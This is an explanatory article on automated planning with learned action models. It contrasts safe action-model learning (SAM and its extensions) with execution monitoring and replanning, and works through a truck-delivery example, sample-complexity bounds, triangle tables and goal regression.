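# Guaranteed plans versus monitoring and replanning when the planning model is learned

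## Two ways to act on a planning model that may be wrong

In artificial intelligence, an automated planner is a program that works out in advance a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. It has no contact with the world and relies on an action model, which describes what each action requires (its preconditions) and what it changes (its effects). If the model is wrong, the planner may return a plan that fails when a robot or software carries it out, or it may find no plan even though a workable one exists. Researchers have dealt with this in two main ways. One is to let the model allow only what the evidence guarantees, so that every plan the planner finds must work. The other is to act on an uncertain model, monitor what happens, and repair or replace the plan when something goes wrong.

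### States, actions and plans

Research on both approaches mostly uses a notation that comes from STRIPS, a planner written at the Stanford Research Institute around 1970 to control a mobile robot. A state is the set of facts that hold at one moment, and any fact outside the set counts as false. An action *a* consists of three sets of facts: its preconditions pre(*a*), the facts it makes true, add(*a*), and the facts it makes false, del(*a*). In the compact version given in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (Faber, Morak and Chrpa, 2021), the action is applicable in a state *s* if pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*. Applying it removes the facts in del(*a*) and then adds those in add(*a*), which produces the state (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*). A plan is a sequence of actions, each applicable in the state produced by the previous one, whose last state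 contains every fact in the goal.

Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, illustrate their work with a delivery problem that has one truck, one package and three places, A, B and C. In STRIPS style its actions look like this:

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move(X, Y) | truck at X | truck at Y | truck at X |
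| Pickup(X) | truck at X, package at X | package in truck | package at X |
| Unload(X) | truck at X, package in truck | package at X | package in truck |

Suppose the truck starts at A, the package is at B, and the goal is to have the package at C. Pickup(B) is not applicable until the truck is at B, so the plan starts with Move(A, B). Pickup(B) then replaces "package at B" with "package in truck", and Move(B, C) followed by Unload(C) completes the delivery.

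X and Y are placeholders for any of the places. Planning languages such as PDDL, the de facto standard, allow placeholders because writing out every case soon becomes unmanageable. With *m* packages and *n* locations, for example, recording where the packages are takes *m* × *n* separate facts (Bercher, Sreedharan and Vallati, 2025, *A Survey on Model Repair in AI Planning*).

### Where the model comes from

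Bercher and colleagues call writing the descriptions tedious and error-prone even for planning experts, so many researchers have a program learn the model from trajectories. A trajectory is a recorded sequence of states and the actions taken between them, ⟨*s*₀, *a*₁, *s*₁, …, *a*ₙ, *s*ₙ⟩, such as a log of a human operator driving the truck. The advantage over reinforcement learning, where a program learns how to act by trial and error, is that the learner does not have to try any action whose outcome it cannot predict.

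The records no longer have to be symbolic. *Learning Lifted Action Models from Unsupervised Visual Traces* (2026) presents a method that learns from images without action labels, though the learner is still given the vocabulary of facts and the actions' names and parameters. Language models can also write an action model directly, but they make errors too. *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (2025) reports a manual check of 27 errors from failed trials of one such system. About a third were wrong preconditions or effects, such as a "put object" action that didn't require the agent to be holding the object.

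Even an error-free log is rarely enough to determine the model. In the four-step delivery above, the package was at B when the truck left A, but the log doesn't show whether this was a condition for leaving A or a coincidence. A second log in which the truck makes the same trip while the package is somewhere else would show that the package didn't have to be at B. The logs contain no evidence about actions that nobody took.

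### How a learned model can be wrong

A learned model may lack a precondition or have a superfluous one, and it may lack an effect or have a false one. With one such error at a time, the delivery from B to C turns out as follows:

| Error | Example | A shortest plan under the faulty model | Result in the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | Pickup(B) lacks "truck at B" | Pickup(B), Move(A, C), Unload(C) | The first action fails, since the truck is still at A |
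| Superfluous precondition | Every Move also needs "package at B" | None | No delivery, though the four-step plan would work |
| Missing effect (addition) | Unload(C) does not add "package at C" | None | No delivery |
| Missing effect (deletion) | Move(X, Y) does not delete "truck at X", and the goal also requires the truck at A | The four-step plan, with no drive home | Every action works, but the truck ends up at C |
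| False effect (addition) | Move(B, C) also adds "package at C" | Move(A, B), Move(B, C) | Both actions work, and the package is still at B |
| False effect (deletion) | Pickup(B) also deletes "truck at B" | None | No delivery |

Some errors in the model let through plans that do not work, and others block plans that would. Only the first kind is revealed when the agent acts. An unnecessary precondition does not cause an action to fail, but keeps the planner from finding a plan.

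A failed action also does not show by itself which action's description is wrong. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) describes a check that runs known good plans through planning models written by a language model. When an action in the plan cannot be applied, the cause may be a wrong precondition of that action or a missing effect of an action several steps earlier.

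The damage a single error does depends on where it is in the model. *Evaluating Planning Model-Learning Algorithms* (Stern, Lamanna and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a learned Unload action that requires the package to be at the unloading place already, when it should require the package to be in the truck. Half of the action's preconditions and all of its effects are correct, but the truck can't deliver anything under this model because a package would have to be at its destination before the truck could unload it there.

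Their measurements support this. They ran four learning programs on 20 standard planning domains, with ten trajectories per domain. In the domain childsnack, two of the programs, OffLAM and NOLAM, missed a precondition, and every plan made with their models failed, even though on average 97 percent of the preconditions in OffLAM's model were correct. In goldminer, OffLAM missed one deletion that never occurred in the trajectories, and again every plan failed. SAM, a cautious program, produced no failing plan in any domain, but it left all the test problems in two domains unsolved, mainly because of needless preconditions. Stern and colleagues also note that a planner tends to choose plans that rely on mistakes that make a goal look easier to reach. For example, the faulty Pickup(B) allows a three-step delivery when the real one takes four steps.

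### Model errors, chance and outside events

A plan can fail even when the action model is correct. The lecture slides *Planning and Acting* give the example of inflating a flat tire, which may work but may also end in a slow hiss, a burst tire or a broken pump. A correct model would list all four outcomes. The spare may also be damaged, in which case the agent was wrong about the current state, not about its actions. Other agents can interfere too. For example, a second driver might collect the package from B while the truck is on its way.

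Retrying Pickup(B) makes sense if it failed because the gripper slipped. But if it failed because the model lacks a precondition, it will fail every time in that state, and a planner that replans from there with the same model is liable to return the same plan.

In practice, this distinction is less clear. The slides also mention the qualification problem, which is that no one can list every precondition of a real action. Suppose Pickup(B) works only when the loading ramp is dry, and the model contains no fact about the ramp. The failures will then depend on the weather, but they will look random to the agent.

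Stern and Juba set these complications aside by assuming that each action's outcome is certain, that the recorded states are complete, and that the agent is uncertain only about its action model. A guarantee that a plan cannot fail holds under those assumptions, but it does not cover the slipping gripper or the second driver.

### The two strategies

The cautious strategy tries to ensure before execution that the plan cannot fail. The learner builds a safe, or conservative, action model, which Juba, Le and Stern (2021) define in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*. Whenever such a model allows an action in a state, the action is applicable there and leads to the state the model predicts. Each action in a plan therefore leads to the state in which the next was planned, so every plan made with the model is sound, meaning that all its actions are applicable in the real world and the last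 one reaches the goal. To build such a model, the learner treats a fact as a precondition of an action if it held every time the action was taken, and drops it if a later trajectory shows the action being taken without it.

Stern and Juba posed this problem in 2017 for agents that must not fail, either because failure would have severe consequences or because they lack the computing power to replan. Their motivating example is a team of nano-robots that identify medical targets and deliver drugs inside a human body. Replanning there is probably impossible, and a failed plan leaves the disease uncured. Such agents also cannot experiment, since an exploratory action might fail, so they can learn only from recorded trajectories of successful plans.

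An agent that follows the recovery strategy focuses on what to do when its plan fails. It plans with the best model available, and perhaps with an optimistic one, which allows every action that the evidence has not ruled out. During execution, it compares what happens with what the plan needs or predicts (execution monitoring). When the two differ, it can compute a new plan from the current state (replanning) or change the broken plan while keeping much of it (plan repair). If it also learns from the failure, it makes its next plan with a better model.

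This approach is much older. *A Theory of Intra-Agent Replanning* (Talamadupula, Smith and colleagues, 2013) traces it to Shakey, the mobile robot that STRIPS was written for. SRI developed Shakey from 1966 through 1972, according to *Shakey The Robot* (Nilsson, 1984). A program named PLANEX supervised the robot's plans. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes a first version, and *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes a fuller one. After each action, PLANEX looked for the latest point from which the rest of the plan would still reach the goal, using a table of what each step needed. It could skip steps that had become unnecessary and repeat steps that had not worked. If the robot found the door to its target room locked, PLANEX might reuse the first part of the plan to send the robot through another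 room. STRIPS had to plan again only when no part of the plan still applied. Fikes and colleagues remark that making a whole new plan after every step would remove many of these difficulties, but they thought it would obviously take too much computation.

They worried about inaccurate sensors, mechanical tolerances and actions that did not do what they should. They had written the action descriptions themselves. Garland and Lesh (2002) came closer to the problem of a faulty model by studying planning with action descriptions that may lack preconditions and effects. Their method used past and current sensor readings to choose what to do next.

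### Soundness and completeness

Planning researchers also call a method sound if every plan it returns is sound. A method is complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. The two properties are independent, and it is easy to get one by giving up the other. Stern and Juba mention the extreme case of a cautious learner that has seen no trajectories. Its model contains no actions, so it never returns a plan and therefore never returns a bad one. A planner that uses an optimistic model will seldom miss a plan because the model rules out an action it needs, but some of the plans it returns will fail.

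Because the cautious planner is incomplete, it may find no plan either because the problem is unsolvable or because it had too few trajectories to learn from. Stern and Juba calculate how often the second explanation applies. Let μ be the share of problems that have a solution, and ε the probability that the planner misses a solution that exists. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a problem is solvable when the planner finds no plan is εμ / (1 − (1 − ε)μ). With μ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, the planner solves 95 percent of the solvable problems, but about 31 percent (0.045 / 0.145) of the problems it fails to solve have a solution.

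### Dead ends and irreversible actions

How serious a plan's failure is depends on what the agent can still do afterward. A dead end is a state from which no sequence of actions reaches the goal. An action is irreversible if no sequence of available actions can restore the earlier state.

The truck problem as it stands has neither. The truck can drive back, and unloading undoes a pickup. *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011) lists Logistics, a benchmark of the same type, among the domains in which every action has an inverse. An agent in such a domain can always retrace its steps, so a goal that was reachable at the start stays reachable.

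Now suppose the only road to C is a one-way descent from B, and no road leads out of C. If the truck drives down without the package, it is in a dead end, because it is stuck at C and the package is still at B. Driving down with the package on board is just as irreversible but does no harm, because all that remains is to unload. So an agent can get from a solvable state into a dead end only through an irreversible action, but many irreversible actions don't lead to dead ends. It also matters when the agent notices a failed pickup, because it can still try something else at B but not at C.

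Reversibility is a matter of degree. In *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) measure the cost of undoing an action, using a shopping program as an example. Reversing an "add to cart" costs one unit. Returning from a shipped order to the filled cart costs at least twelve: ten to return the item, one to search again and one to add it again. The item may become unavailable at that last step, and the program might have to repeat the search any number of times, so the worst-case cost has no upper limit. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent ask a human before taking an action if the cost of undoing it has no acceptable bound.

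## Learning a model whose plans cannot fail

Safe Action Model (SAM) learning implements the cautious strategy. Stern and Juba developed it in 2017 for fully specified actions such as Move(A, B). Juba and colleagues named it in 2021, when they extended it to actions with placeholders, such as Move(X, Y). The output is an ordinary action model, so any standard planner can use it.

### What a successful action reveals

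The 2017 version describes a state with variables instead of a list of facts. The truck problem has two variables, the position of the truck (A, B or C) and the position of the package (A, B, C or in the truck). An effect replaces a variable's value, so the model needs no separate list of deletions.

The learner cuts each trajectory into steps ⟨*s*, *a*, *s*′⟩, where *s* is the state before action *a* and *s*′ is the state after it. Taken over all the recorded steps of *a*, these states set limits on its real preconditions and effects:

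∅ ⊆ pre(*a*) ⊆ ⋂ *s*

⋃ (*s*′ \ *s*) ⊆ eff(*a*) ⊆ ⋂ *s*′

A value that was absent before at least one successful execution of an action cannot be a precondition of that action. The real preconditions are therefore among the values shared by all the states before the action. There may be far fewer preconditions than shared values, or none, because the states could share all those values by coincidence. A value that was absent before the action and present after it must be an effect, since by assumption nothing else changes the state. A value that was absent after at least one execution cannot be an effect.

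Every model within these limits fits the trajectories equally well. SAM picks the one with the most preconditions and the fewest effects. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024), which shows how to represent all the fitting models at once, calls this choice pessimistic. An optimistic learner would pick the model with the fewest preconditions.

The program starts by assuming that each action has every possible precondition and no effects. For each recorded step, it then removes the action's preconditions that did not hold and adds the changes that occurred as effects. The model omits any action that appears in no trajectory.

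### The truck after one trajectory and after two

In Stern and Juba's first trajectory, the truck drives from A to B, picks up the package, drives to C and unloads. Each action occurs once, so the learner takes the whole state before each action as that action's preconditions. Their second trajectory includes both moves, but with the package in a different place than in the first.

| Action | Preconditions after one trajectory | Preconditions after two | Effect |
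|---|---|---|---|
| Move(A, B) | truck at A, package at B | truck at A | truck at B |
| Pickup(B) | truck at B, package at B | the same | package in truck |
| Move(B, C) | truck at B, package in truck | truck at B | truck at C |
| Unload(C) | truck at C, package in truck | the same | package at C |

After one trajectory, the planner can do little more than repeat the delivery. If the truck is at A, the package is at C and the goal is to have the truck at B, it finds no plan, although a single move would achieve the goal. The second trajectory removes the two superfluous preconditions, so all four actions then have exactly their real ones. The other eight actions are still missing from the model. For example, the planner cannot send the truck back from C, because neither trajectory includes that move.

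The first trajectory also leaves the effects of Move(A, B) uncertain. The package was at B both before and after the move, so based on the log, the move might always put the package at B, wherever it was before. SAM leaves this possible effect out of the model, which looks dangerous because an effect unknown to the planner could spoil a later step.

### Why an unseen effect cannot spoil the plan

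Stern and Juba prove that it cannot. Take any state in which the learned model allows an action.

1. The real preconditions are all among the learned ones. The state satisfies the learned ones, so the action is applicable in the real world.
2. If the model lists an effect on a variable, some trajectory showed that change. The effect is real, and the model predicts the variable's new value correctly.
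3. If the model lists no effect on a variable and the action really has none, the variable keeps its value in the model and in the world.
4. Suppose instead that the action really sets the variable to some value *v*, but no trajectory showed it changing. The effect occurs every time, so the variable had the value *v* after every recorded execution. It never changed, so it also had the value *v* before every one. That makes *v* one of the learned preconditions. The variable must therefore already have the value *v* now, and setting it to *v* again changes nothing.

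The predicted state is therefore the real one, so the model is safe and every plan made with it is sound.

In the truck problem, the model requires the package to be at B before Move(A, B) for as long as the move might put the package there. In the second trajectory, the truck arrives at B while the package stays elsewhere, which rules out both the precondition and the effect. In general, the model drops a precondition only when the action succeeds without it, and that same step shows whether the action makes the condition true.

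The benchmark tests by Stern and colleagues include a real case from the goldminer domain. One action deletes a fact, but this deletion never occurred in the trajectories, so neither SAM nor OffLAM learned it. SAM, however, had kept the fact's absence as a precondition of the action. Its model solved every test problem, while OffLAM's plans all failed.

Juba and colleagues also prove that no other safe model learned from the same trajectories allows more plans than SAM's. If a fact held before every recorded execution of an action, the real action may require it, so a model that dropped the requirement could be unsafe.

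### How many trajectories are enough

The guarantee holds after a single trajectory, or none. More trajectories only raise the chance that the planner finds a plan. To calculate that chance, Stern and Juba assume that the demonstrated problems and the future ones come independently from the same source, such as the orders that reach a delivery company. They show that the following number of trajectories is sufficient:

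*m* ≥ (2 ln *d*) |*A*| / ε · (|*X*| + log₂(2|*A*| / δ))

- *m* is the number of trajectories.
- |*A*| is the number of actions, with Move(A, B) and Move(B, C) counted separately.
- |*X*| is the number of variables, and *d* is the largest number of values that any of them can take.
- ε is the acceptable probability that the planner misses the solution to a solvable problem.
- δ is the acceptable probability that the trajectories turn out so unrepresentative that the planner misses more than that.

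The truck problem has 2 variables, at most 4 values per variable and 12 actions (six moves, three pickups and three unloadings). With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the first factor is 2 × 1.386 × 12 / 0.1 ≈ 333 and the second is 2 + log₂ 480 ≈ 10.9, so their product is about 3,630 trajectories.

That is far more than such a small problem needs. Each pickup and each unloading takes one example to learn, because its real preconditions fix both variables. Each move takes two examples, with the package in different positions. A single trajectory of 18 actions can include all of these examples. The truck makes the six moves while the package lies at A, then picks it up and makes the six moves again, unloading once at each place and picking the package up again at B and C.

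The bound is so much larger because it has to hold for any source of problems. The planner can miss a solution because the model lacks an action or because a learned precondition is too strict, and the proof allows a probability of ε/2 for each. The learner may therefore miss actions that occur in less than a share ε/(2|*A*|) of the trajectories, here one in 240. Seeing every more common action at least once, with the required confidence, can take about 1,480 trajectories. For the preconditions, the proof adds up the risk from every possible set of them, at most *d* to the power |*X*||*A*| by the paper's count, or 4²⁴ here. This takes about 740 trajectories. (Strictly, each variable has five options, since an action may also have no precondition on it, but that only raises 740 to about 850.) The theorem covers both requirements with a single formula, which gives a larger number than either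 requires. It also counts each trajectory as one observation, however many actions it contains.

The bound on the number of trajectories rises in proportion to 1/ε, which matters to anyone relying on the planner's refusals. In the earlier example, 31 percent of the refused problems had a solution. Lowering that share to 5 percent takes an ε of about 0.006, which raises the truck's bound to about 62,000 trajectories.

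There are also no trajectories for any harder problems that the demonstrators could not solve. Stern and Juba point out that the result therefore measures the planner against the demonstrators' abilities, not against all solvable problems.

### Learning from every truck and every road at once

The 2017 method learns about Move(A, B) and Move(B, C) separately. Adding a fourth place to the truck problem adds eight actions, and the learner needs a recorded example of each. Juba and colleagues removed this limitation by replacing the objects in a recorded step with the action's placeholders. "Truck at A" before Move(A, B) becomes "truck at X" before Move(X, Y), so every recorded drive counts as evidence about driving in general.

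The learner also considers only facts about an action's parameters. Move's parameters are a truck and two places, so the learner can never mistake a package's position for a precondition. In the paper's delivery example, one trajectory with two drives is enough to learn Move exactly, and three short trajectories are enough to learn the whole domain.

The sufficient number of trajectories no longer depends on the number of objects. With ε and δ both at 0.05, 324 trajectories are enough for the delivery example. At the same settings, the 2017 formula gives about 7,260 for three places, and that number grows with each added place.

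This version also requires an action's placeholders to stand for different objects. If the same object fills placeholders X and Y and that object changes, the learner cannot determine whether the change belongs to X, to Y or to both. Juba and colleagues give an extended version that splits such an action into several variants, each usable only where its result is certain, but the number of variants can grow exponentially.

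They tested SAM on twelve domains from the International Planning Competition, all of which meet this condition. A planner using the real model produced the trajectories, and the researchers gave SAM one step at a time until its model was equivalent to the real one. One trajectory was enough in eleven domains, and Parking needed two. The number of steps ranged from 1 for the sliding-tile puzzle to 72 for the largest Parking problem. FAMA, a learner that guarantees only that its model fits the trajectories, never needed fewer steps and often needed more. On a floor-painting problem with a 5 × 4 grid and two robots, SAM needed 16 steps and FAMA needed 52.

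Juba and colleagues could stop at the right moment because they had the real model to compare with. An agent in the field would not know that its model was complete. Later benchmark tests by Stern and colleagues, which include eleven of the twelve domains, also suggest that the result is less general. Of the situations in which an action was applicable, SAM's model still wrongly excluded 7 percent in the floor-painting domain, 11 percent in Parking and 23 percent in Satellite after ten trajectories. Stern and colleagues mention that SAM keeps many needless negative preconditions, which require some fact to be false. The earlier comparison may have treated these differently.

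### What the guarantee costs

The price is that the planner refuses problems it could have solved. With ten trajectories per domain, Stern and colleagues found that SAM's models solved every test problem in 13 of 20 domains and 80 or 90 percent in three more. In the other four they solved 20 percent or less. OffLAM solved everything in those four, but it failed completely in two domains where SAM succeeded:

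| Domain | Solved with SAM's model | Solved with OffLAM's model | OffLAM plans that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| elevators | 10% | 100% | None |
| nomystery | 0% | 100% | None |
| rovers | 20% | 100% | None |
| tpp | 0% | 100% | None |
| childsnack | 100% | 0% | All |
| goldminer | 100% | 0% | All |

OffLAM had the better average, but the trajectories alone would not have told a user which two domains its models would fail in.

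Most of SAM's refusals came from negative preconditions. OffLAM assumes, correctly for these domains, that there are none. SAM still could not safely have dropped them, because in goldminer an unnecessary negative precondition protected the plan from the unseen deletion. Dropping them is safe only if the designer knows both that actions have no negative preconditions and that they never delete a fact they do not require. The benchmark lists goldminer as one of three domains where the second condition fails. SAM assumes neither condition, so it has to keep the negative preconditions to guarantee its plans. A designer who knows that both conditions hold can get the same guarantee with fewer refusals.

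Learning a more expressive model takes more data. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (2024) extends SAM to actions whose effects depend on the situation, and proves that the learned model is still safe. Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration*, tested this extension, Conditional-SAM, with 100 recorded actions per domain. Its models solved 98 percent or more of the tasks in two domains, 82 and 60 percent in two others, 10 percent in CityCar and none in Nurikabe. Jewett and colleagues explain that in the larger domains, strict safety required more data than the 100 actions provided. Their own learner chooses which actions to try, and some of them may fail. Its models solved at least 96 percent of the tasks in five of the domains and 70 percent in CityCar.

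A SAM agent can't close this gap by itself, because it may not experiment and it learns nothing from executing its own plans. Every action in those plans starts from a state that satisfies all of the action's learned preconditions, so the agent can't eliminate any of them, and the model already predicts every change that follows. The model improves only when someone else demonstrates an action that it would have ruled out. *Online Learning of Numeric Action Models for Planning* (Mordoch, Benyamin and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by keeping both a safe model and an optimistic one.

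### What the guarantee assumes

The learner must see every state completely and correctly. SAM never restores a precondition it has removed, so one sensor misreading of the truck's position before a pickup may permanently remove the requirement that the truck be at the package's location. A misreading after an action can add a false effect. Juba and colleagues believe the method can tolerate random errors if every fact has the same error rate or the rates are known, but the model would then be safe only with high probability. Jewett and colleagues tested Conditional-SAM on a real robot arm with about 5 percent noise and found that the learned model gave no plan for any of ten tasks with magnetic blocks.

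A condition missing from the vocabulary, such as the need for a dry loading ramp, has a similar result. SAM cannot learn this requirement from the log of a dry week, so the guarantee will fail on the first wet day.

The actions must be deterministic, and the rules of the world must not change between the demonstrations and the plan. If a road closes, for example, a plan can fail. No other agent may change the world during the demonstrations either, because SAM would record that change as an effect of whatever action was under way. A change in the problems is less serious. If the company starts to receive unusual orders, the planner may fail to find plans for more of them than ε allows, but the plans it does find will still work.

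Finally, the real actions must fit the language of the model. Basic SAM assumes that an action requires every fact in a list to hold and always has the same effects. An extended version can allow conditions with alternatives, such as "the truck has fuel or is on a slope", if each condition contains only a few facts, but the number of trajectories needed rises steeply with that limit. *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues, 2023) shows why some extensions will remain out of reach. A learner that sees only successful actions has to infer preconditions from positive examples alone, so it cannot efficiently learn any type of rule that is too hard to learn from such examples.

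Juba and colleagues consider their assumptions reasonable for video games and other digital environments, and for warehouses built for robots and fitted with reliable sensors. The assumptions are harder to justify for the nano-robots that motivated the work, because a human body is neither fully observable nor free of outside events.

### When actions have uncertain outcomes

The safety proof assumes that an action's effects occur every time. Suppose a pickup crushes the package once in 500 attempts. A hundred trajectories will probably not include a crushed package, and one successful pickup doesn't show that later ones will be safe, as it would if effects were deterministic. Juba and Stern (2022), in *Learning Probably Approximately Complete and Safe Action Models for Stochastic Worlds*, conclude that strict safety is not achievable in stochastic domains and propose a weaker guarantee with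 a method called SAM+.

SAM+ learns preconditions as before. For each effect, it estimates a range of probabilities, using only executions that started without the fact in question, since the others cannot show whether the action brings it about. Let *n* be the number of these executions and *k* the number after which the fact held. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of the effect lies in the range *k*/*n* ± √(ln(2/δ) / (2*n*)). For example, if 180 of 200 pickups succeed, a δ of 0.05 gives a range from about 80 to nearly 100 percent. If an effect never occurred in the 200 attempts, a tighter bound, ln(1/δ)/*n*, gives an upper limit of 1.5 percent. SAM+ uses a much smaller δ for each range so that all of them are likely to be correct at once.

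For each course of action, the planner then calculates the chance of reaching the goal under the least favorable probabilities within the ranges, and it picks the one with the highest chance. Juba and Stern prove that, with enough trajectories, this planner succeeds with a probability of at least *p* − ε, where *p* is the success rate of the demonstrators. If the demonstrators failed in three deliveries out of ten, the agent may still fail slightly more often than that.

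The data requirement is again a worst case, and here it is of no practical use as a target. The sufficient number of trajectories is

*m* ≥ 4096 |*A*|² |*F*|³ *L*² / ((1 − ε)⁴ ε⁴) · ln(4|*F*||*A*| / δ)

where |*F*| is the number of facts and *L* is the average length of a demonstration. For a domain the size of the truck problem, with 7 facts, 12 actions and four-step deliveries, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 give more than 400 trillion trajectories. The formula does establish that the requirement grows polynomially with the size of the domain and not exponentially, which is what Juba and Stern set out to prove.

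SAM+ also assumes that the facts in the next state change independently. A pickup that may fail violates this assumption, because "package in truck" becomes true exactly when "package at B" becomes false. A model that treated the two facts as independent would assign some probability to the package being in both places. Juba and Stern suggest representing linked facts as a single variable with several values, like the package's position in the 2017 version, and describe this extension as straightforward.

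## Detecting that a plan no longer works

When the model may be wrong or outcomes are uncertain, a plan can stop working at any step. The agent has to notice this, preferably while it can still respond. How early it notices depends on what its monitor compares with the observed state.

### Three things a monitor can check

The simplest monitor checks the preconditions of the next action just before the agent takes it. A monitor can also check after each action whether the predicted effects occurred. The most thorough monitor checks whether the remaining actions would still work from the current state and reach the goal.

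Take the four-step delivery Move(A, B), Pickup(B), Move(B, C), Unload(C), and suppose that the agent observes the whole state before and after each action. The table shows where the truck is when each check detects a problem:

| What goes wrong | Next action's preconditions | Last action's effects | Rest of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another driver takes the package from B before the truck leaves A | At B, before the pickup | At B, after a failed pickup | At A |
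| The gripper slips at B | At C, before unloading | At B | At B |
| The package sticks in the truck at C | Never | At C | At C |

After the gripper slips, the precondition check doesn't stop the empty truck from driving on, because Move(B, C) requires only that the truck be at B. If the road to C is a one-way descent, the agent detects the failure only when the truck can no longer go back. The effect check detects the slip at once, but it detects the theft only after the agent has tried to pick up the missing package.

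Comparing the entire observed state with the predicted state would catch all three problems as early as checking the rest of the plan. But it would also raise an alarm over differences that don't affect the plan, such as a second truck arriving at A. A good monitor has to track which facts the rest of the plan depends on.

### Triangle tables

PLANEX, the program that supervised Shakey's plans, found those facts with what Fikes and colleagues called a triangle table. Each row lists what one action needs, and the columns show where each fact comes from. This is the table for the delivery, without the facts that no later step uses:

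| Needed for | Start | Move(A, B) | Pickup(B) | Move(B, C) | Unload(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move(A, B) | truck at A | | | | |
| Pickup(B) | package at B | truck at B | | | |
| Move(B, C) | | truck at B | | | |
| Unload(C) | | | package in truck | truck at C | |
| Goal | | | | | package at C |

The plan can resume at Move(B, C) if the facts in one block of the table already hold. The block covers the row for Move(B, C) and all the rows below it, in the columns to the left of the one headed Move(B, C). Its entries are "truck at B" and "package in truck". The remaining actions supply everything further right, so those facts need not hold yet. Fikes and colleagues call such a block a kernel.

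PLANEX checks the kernels from the goal row upward until it finds one that is true. If the goal row is true, it stops. Otherwise, the robot takes the action for the first true kernel. After a slipped pickup, the kernel for Move(B, C) is false but the one for Pickup(B) is true, so the robot tries the pickup again.

Each test required running a theorem prover, which was slow. Fikes therefore designed PLANEX's search to test each table entry at most once and to rule out every kernel that contains a false entry.

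Fikes also traces the procedure through an imagined task in which the robot has to push three boxes together but starts with a wrong map. It bumps into a box that the map lacks, photographs it, adds it to the map and tries again. It then finds two of the boxes already side by side, so PLANEX skips the push that would have brought them together. When a door that should be open turns out to be closed, no kernel holds any longer, and STRIPS plans a route through other doors.

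### Computing the conditions backward

*Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution* (Fritz and McIlraith, 2007) showed that this kind of monitoring amounts to goal regression, which computes what must be true before an action for something else to be true after it. Earlier systems produced such conditions as part of their own planning method, but with regression a monitor can compute them for a plan from any planner.

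Let *G* be the set of facts that must hold after action *a*. If *a* deletes one of them, no earlier state will do. Otherwise the condition before the action is

R(*G*, *a*) = (*G* \ add(*a*)) ∪ pre(*a*)

The computation starts with the goal and works back from the last action to the first. At each action, it removes the facts that the action adds, since they need not hold beforehand, and includes the action's preconditions.

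The goal of the delivery is "package at C". Unload(C) adds this fact, so it drops out, and the preconditions "truck at C" and "package in truck" take its place. The action before that, Move(B, C), adds "truck at C" and requires "truck at B", while "package in truck" carries over unchanged. Two more steps complete the list:

| Remaining plan | What must be true now |
|---|---|
| Nothing | package at C |
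| Unload(C) | truck at C, package in truck |
| Move(B, C), Unload(C) | truck at B, package in truck |
| Pickup(B), Move(B, C), Unload(C) | truck at B, package at B |
| The whole plan | truck at A, package at B |

These conditions are the same as the kernels. The monitor checks them in order and stops at the first one that holds. Fritz and McIlraith prove that the monitor continues the plan exactly when some remainder of the plan is still valid according to the action model, and that it always picks the shortest valid remainder.

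The truck problem has 12 states, because the truck can be in three positions and the package in four. In seven of them, the agent has already reached the goal or can reach it by following the delivery plan from some step to the end. In the other five, the agent needs a new plan. For example, it needs one when the truck is at A with the package already on board, because the plan contains no move from A to C.

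Only changes to these conditions can trigger an alarm. Once the package is in the truck at B, only two facts matter, so the monitor doesn't have to check whether a second package has turned up at A or another truck has broken down. Fritz and McIlraith point out that an agent with limited sensors can use the conditions to decide what to observe.

### Plans without a fixed order

A single sequence is often stricter than necessary. Suppose two trucks are parked at C, each with a package to unload, and the plan is to unload truck 1 and then truck 2. Before the agent starts, someone else unloads truck 2. The sequence now has no usable remainder, because both the whole plan and its last step require a package in truck 2. If the plan were in the opposite order, it would be half finished, with only truck 1 left to unload.

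*Monitoring the Execution of Partial-Order Plans via Regression* (Muise, McIlraith and Beck, 2011) solved this problem for partial-order plans, which fix the order of two actions only where it matters. The method regresses the goal through all the permitted orders together, sharing the work among those that end with the same actions. This gives a list of conditions, each with an action to take, starting with those closest to the goal. The method then compiles the list into a decision diagram, a kind of flowchart that tests one fact after another and ends in either an action or a call to replan.

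Muise and colleagues compared monitoring a partial-order plan with monitoring a single sequence on five domains from the International Planning Competition. The partial-order plans could continue in up to 2.5 times as many states, though on some problems there was no difference. The count is approximate because it includes states that can never occur. The diagram also made finding the next action 2 to 17 times faster, even when both methods monitored the same single sequence. Sometimes this saved only milliseconds.

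The gains were larger in small domains designed to show them. When a plan consisted of independent actions, the advantage in the number of states grew exponentially with the number of actions. In another test, a randomly chosen fact became false at every step. The partial-order method always reached the goal, while the sequential method's success rate fell toward zero as plans became longer.

Because of this flexibility, a plan with *k* independent actions has 2ᵏ − 1 different conditions, which Muise and colleagues found unwieldy for more than 15 actions. The diagram can also become exponentially large for a single sequence, although they never saw this in their experiments.

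### Whether the plan is still the best one

A plan may still work but no longer be the best choice. Fritz and McIlraith give the example of an agent that buys goods at one of two markets. Suppose market 1 costs 10 in driving and 5 per item, and market 2 costs 20 in driving and 3 per item. For four items, market 1 is cheaper (30 against 32). If the order grows to six items, market 2 is cheaper (38 against 40). The plan to go to market 1 would still succeed, so none of the checks described so far would detect a problem.

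Their monitor therefore also keeps the alternatives that the planner considered, with a formula for each one's cost in terms of the current state. After an unexpected change, it recalculates only the formulas that contain a changed fact. If an alternative now looks better than the plan, the monitor triggers replanning. It ignores a new price at a market that appears in none of the alternatives, because no formula depends on that price.

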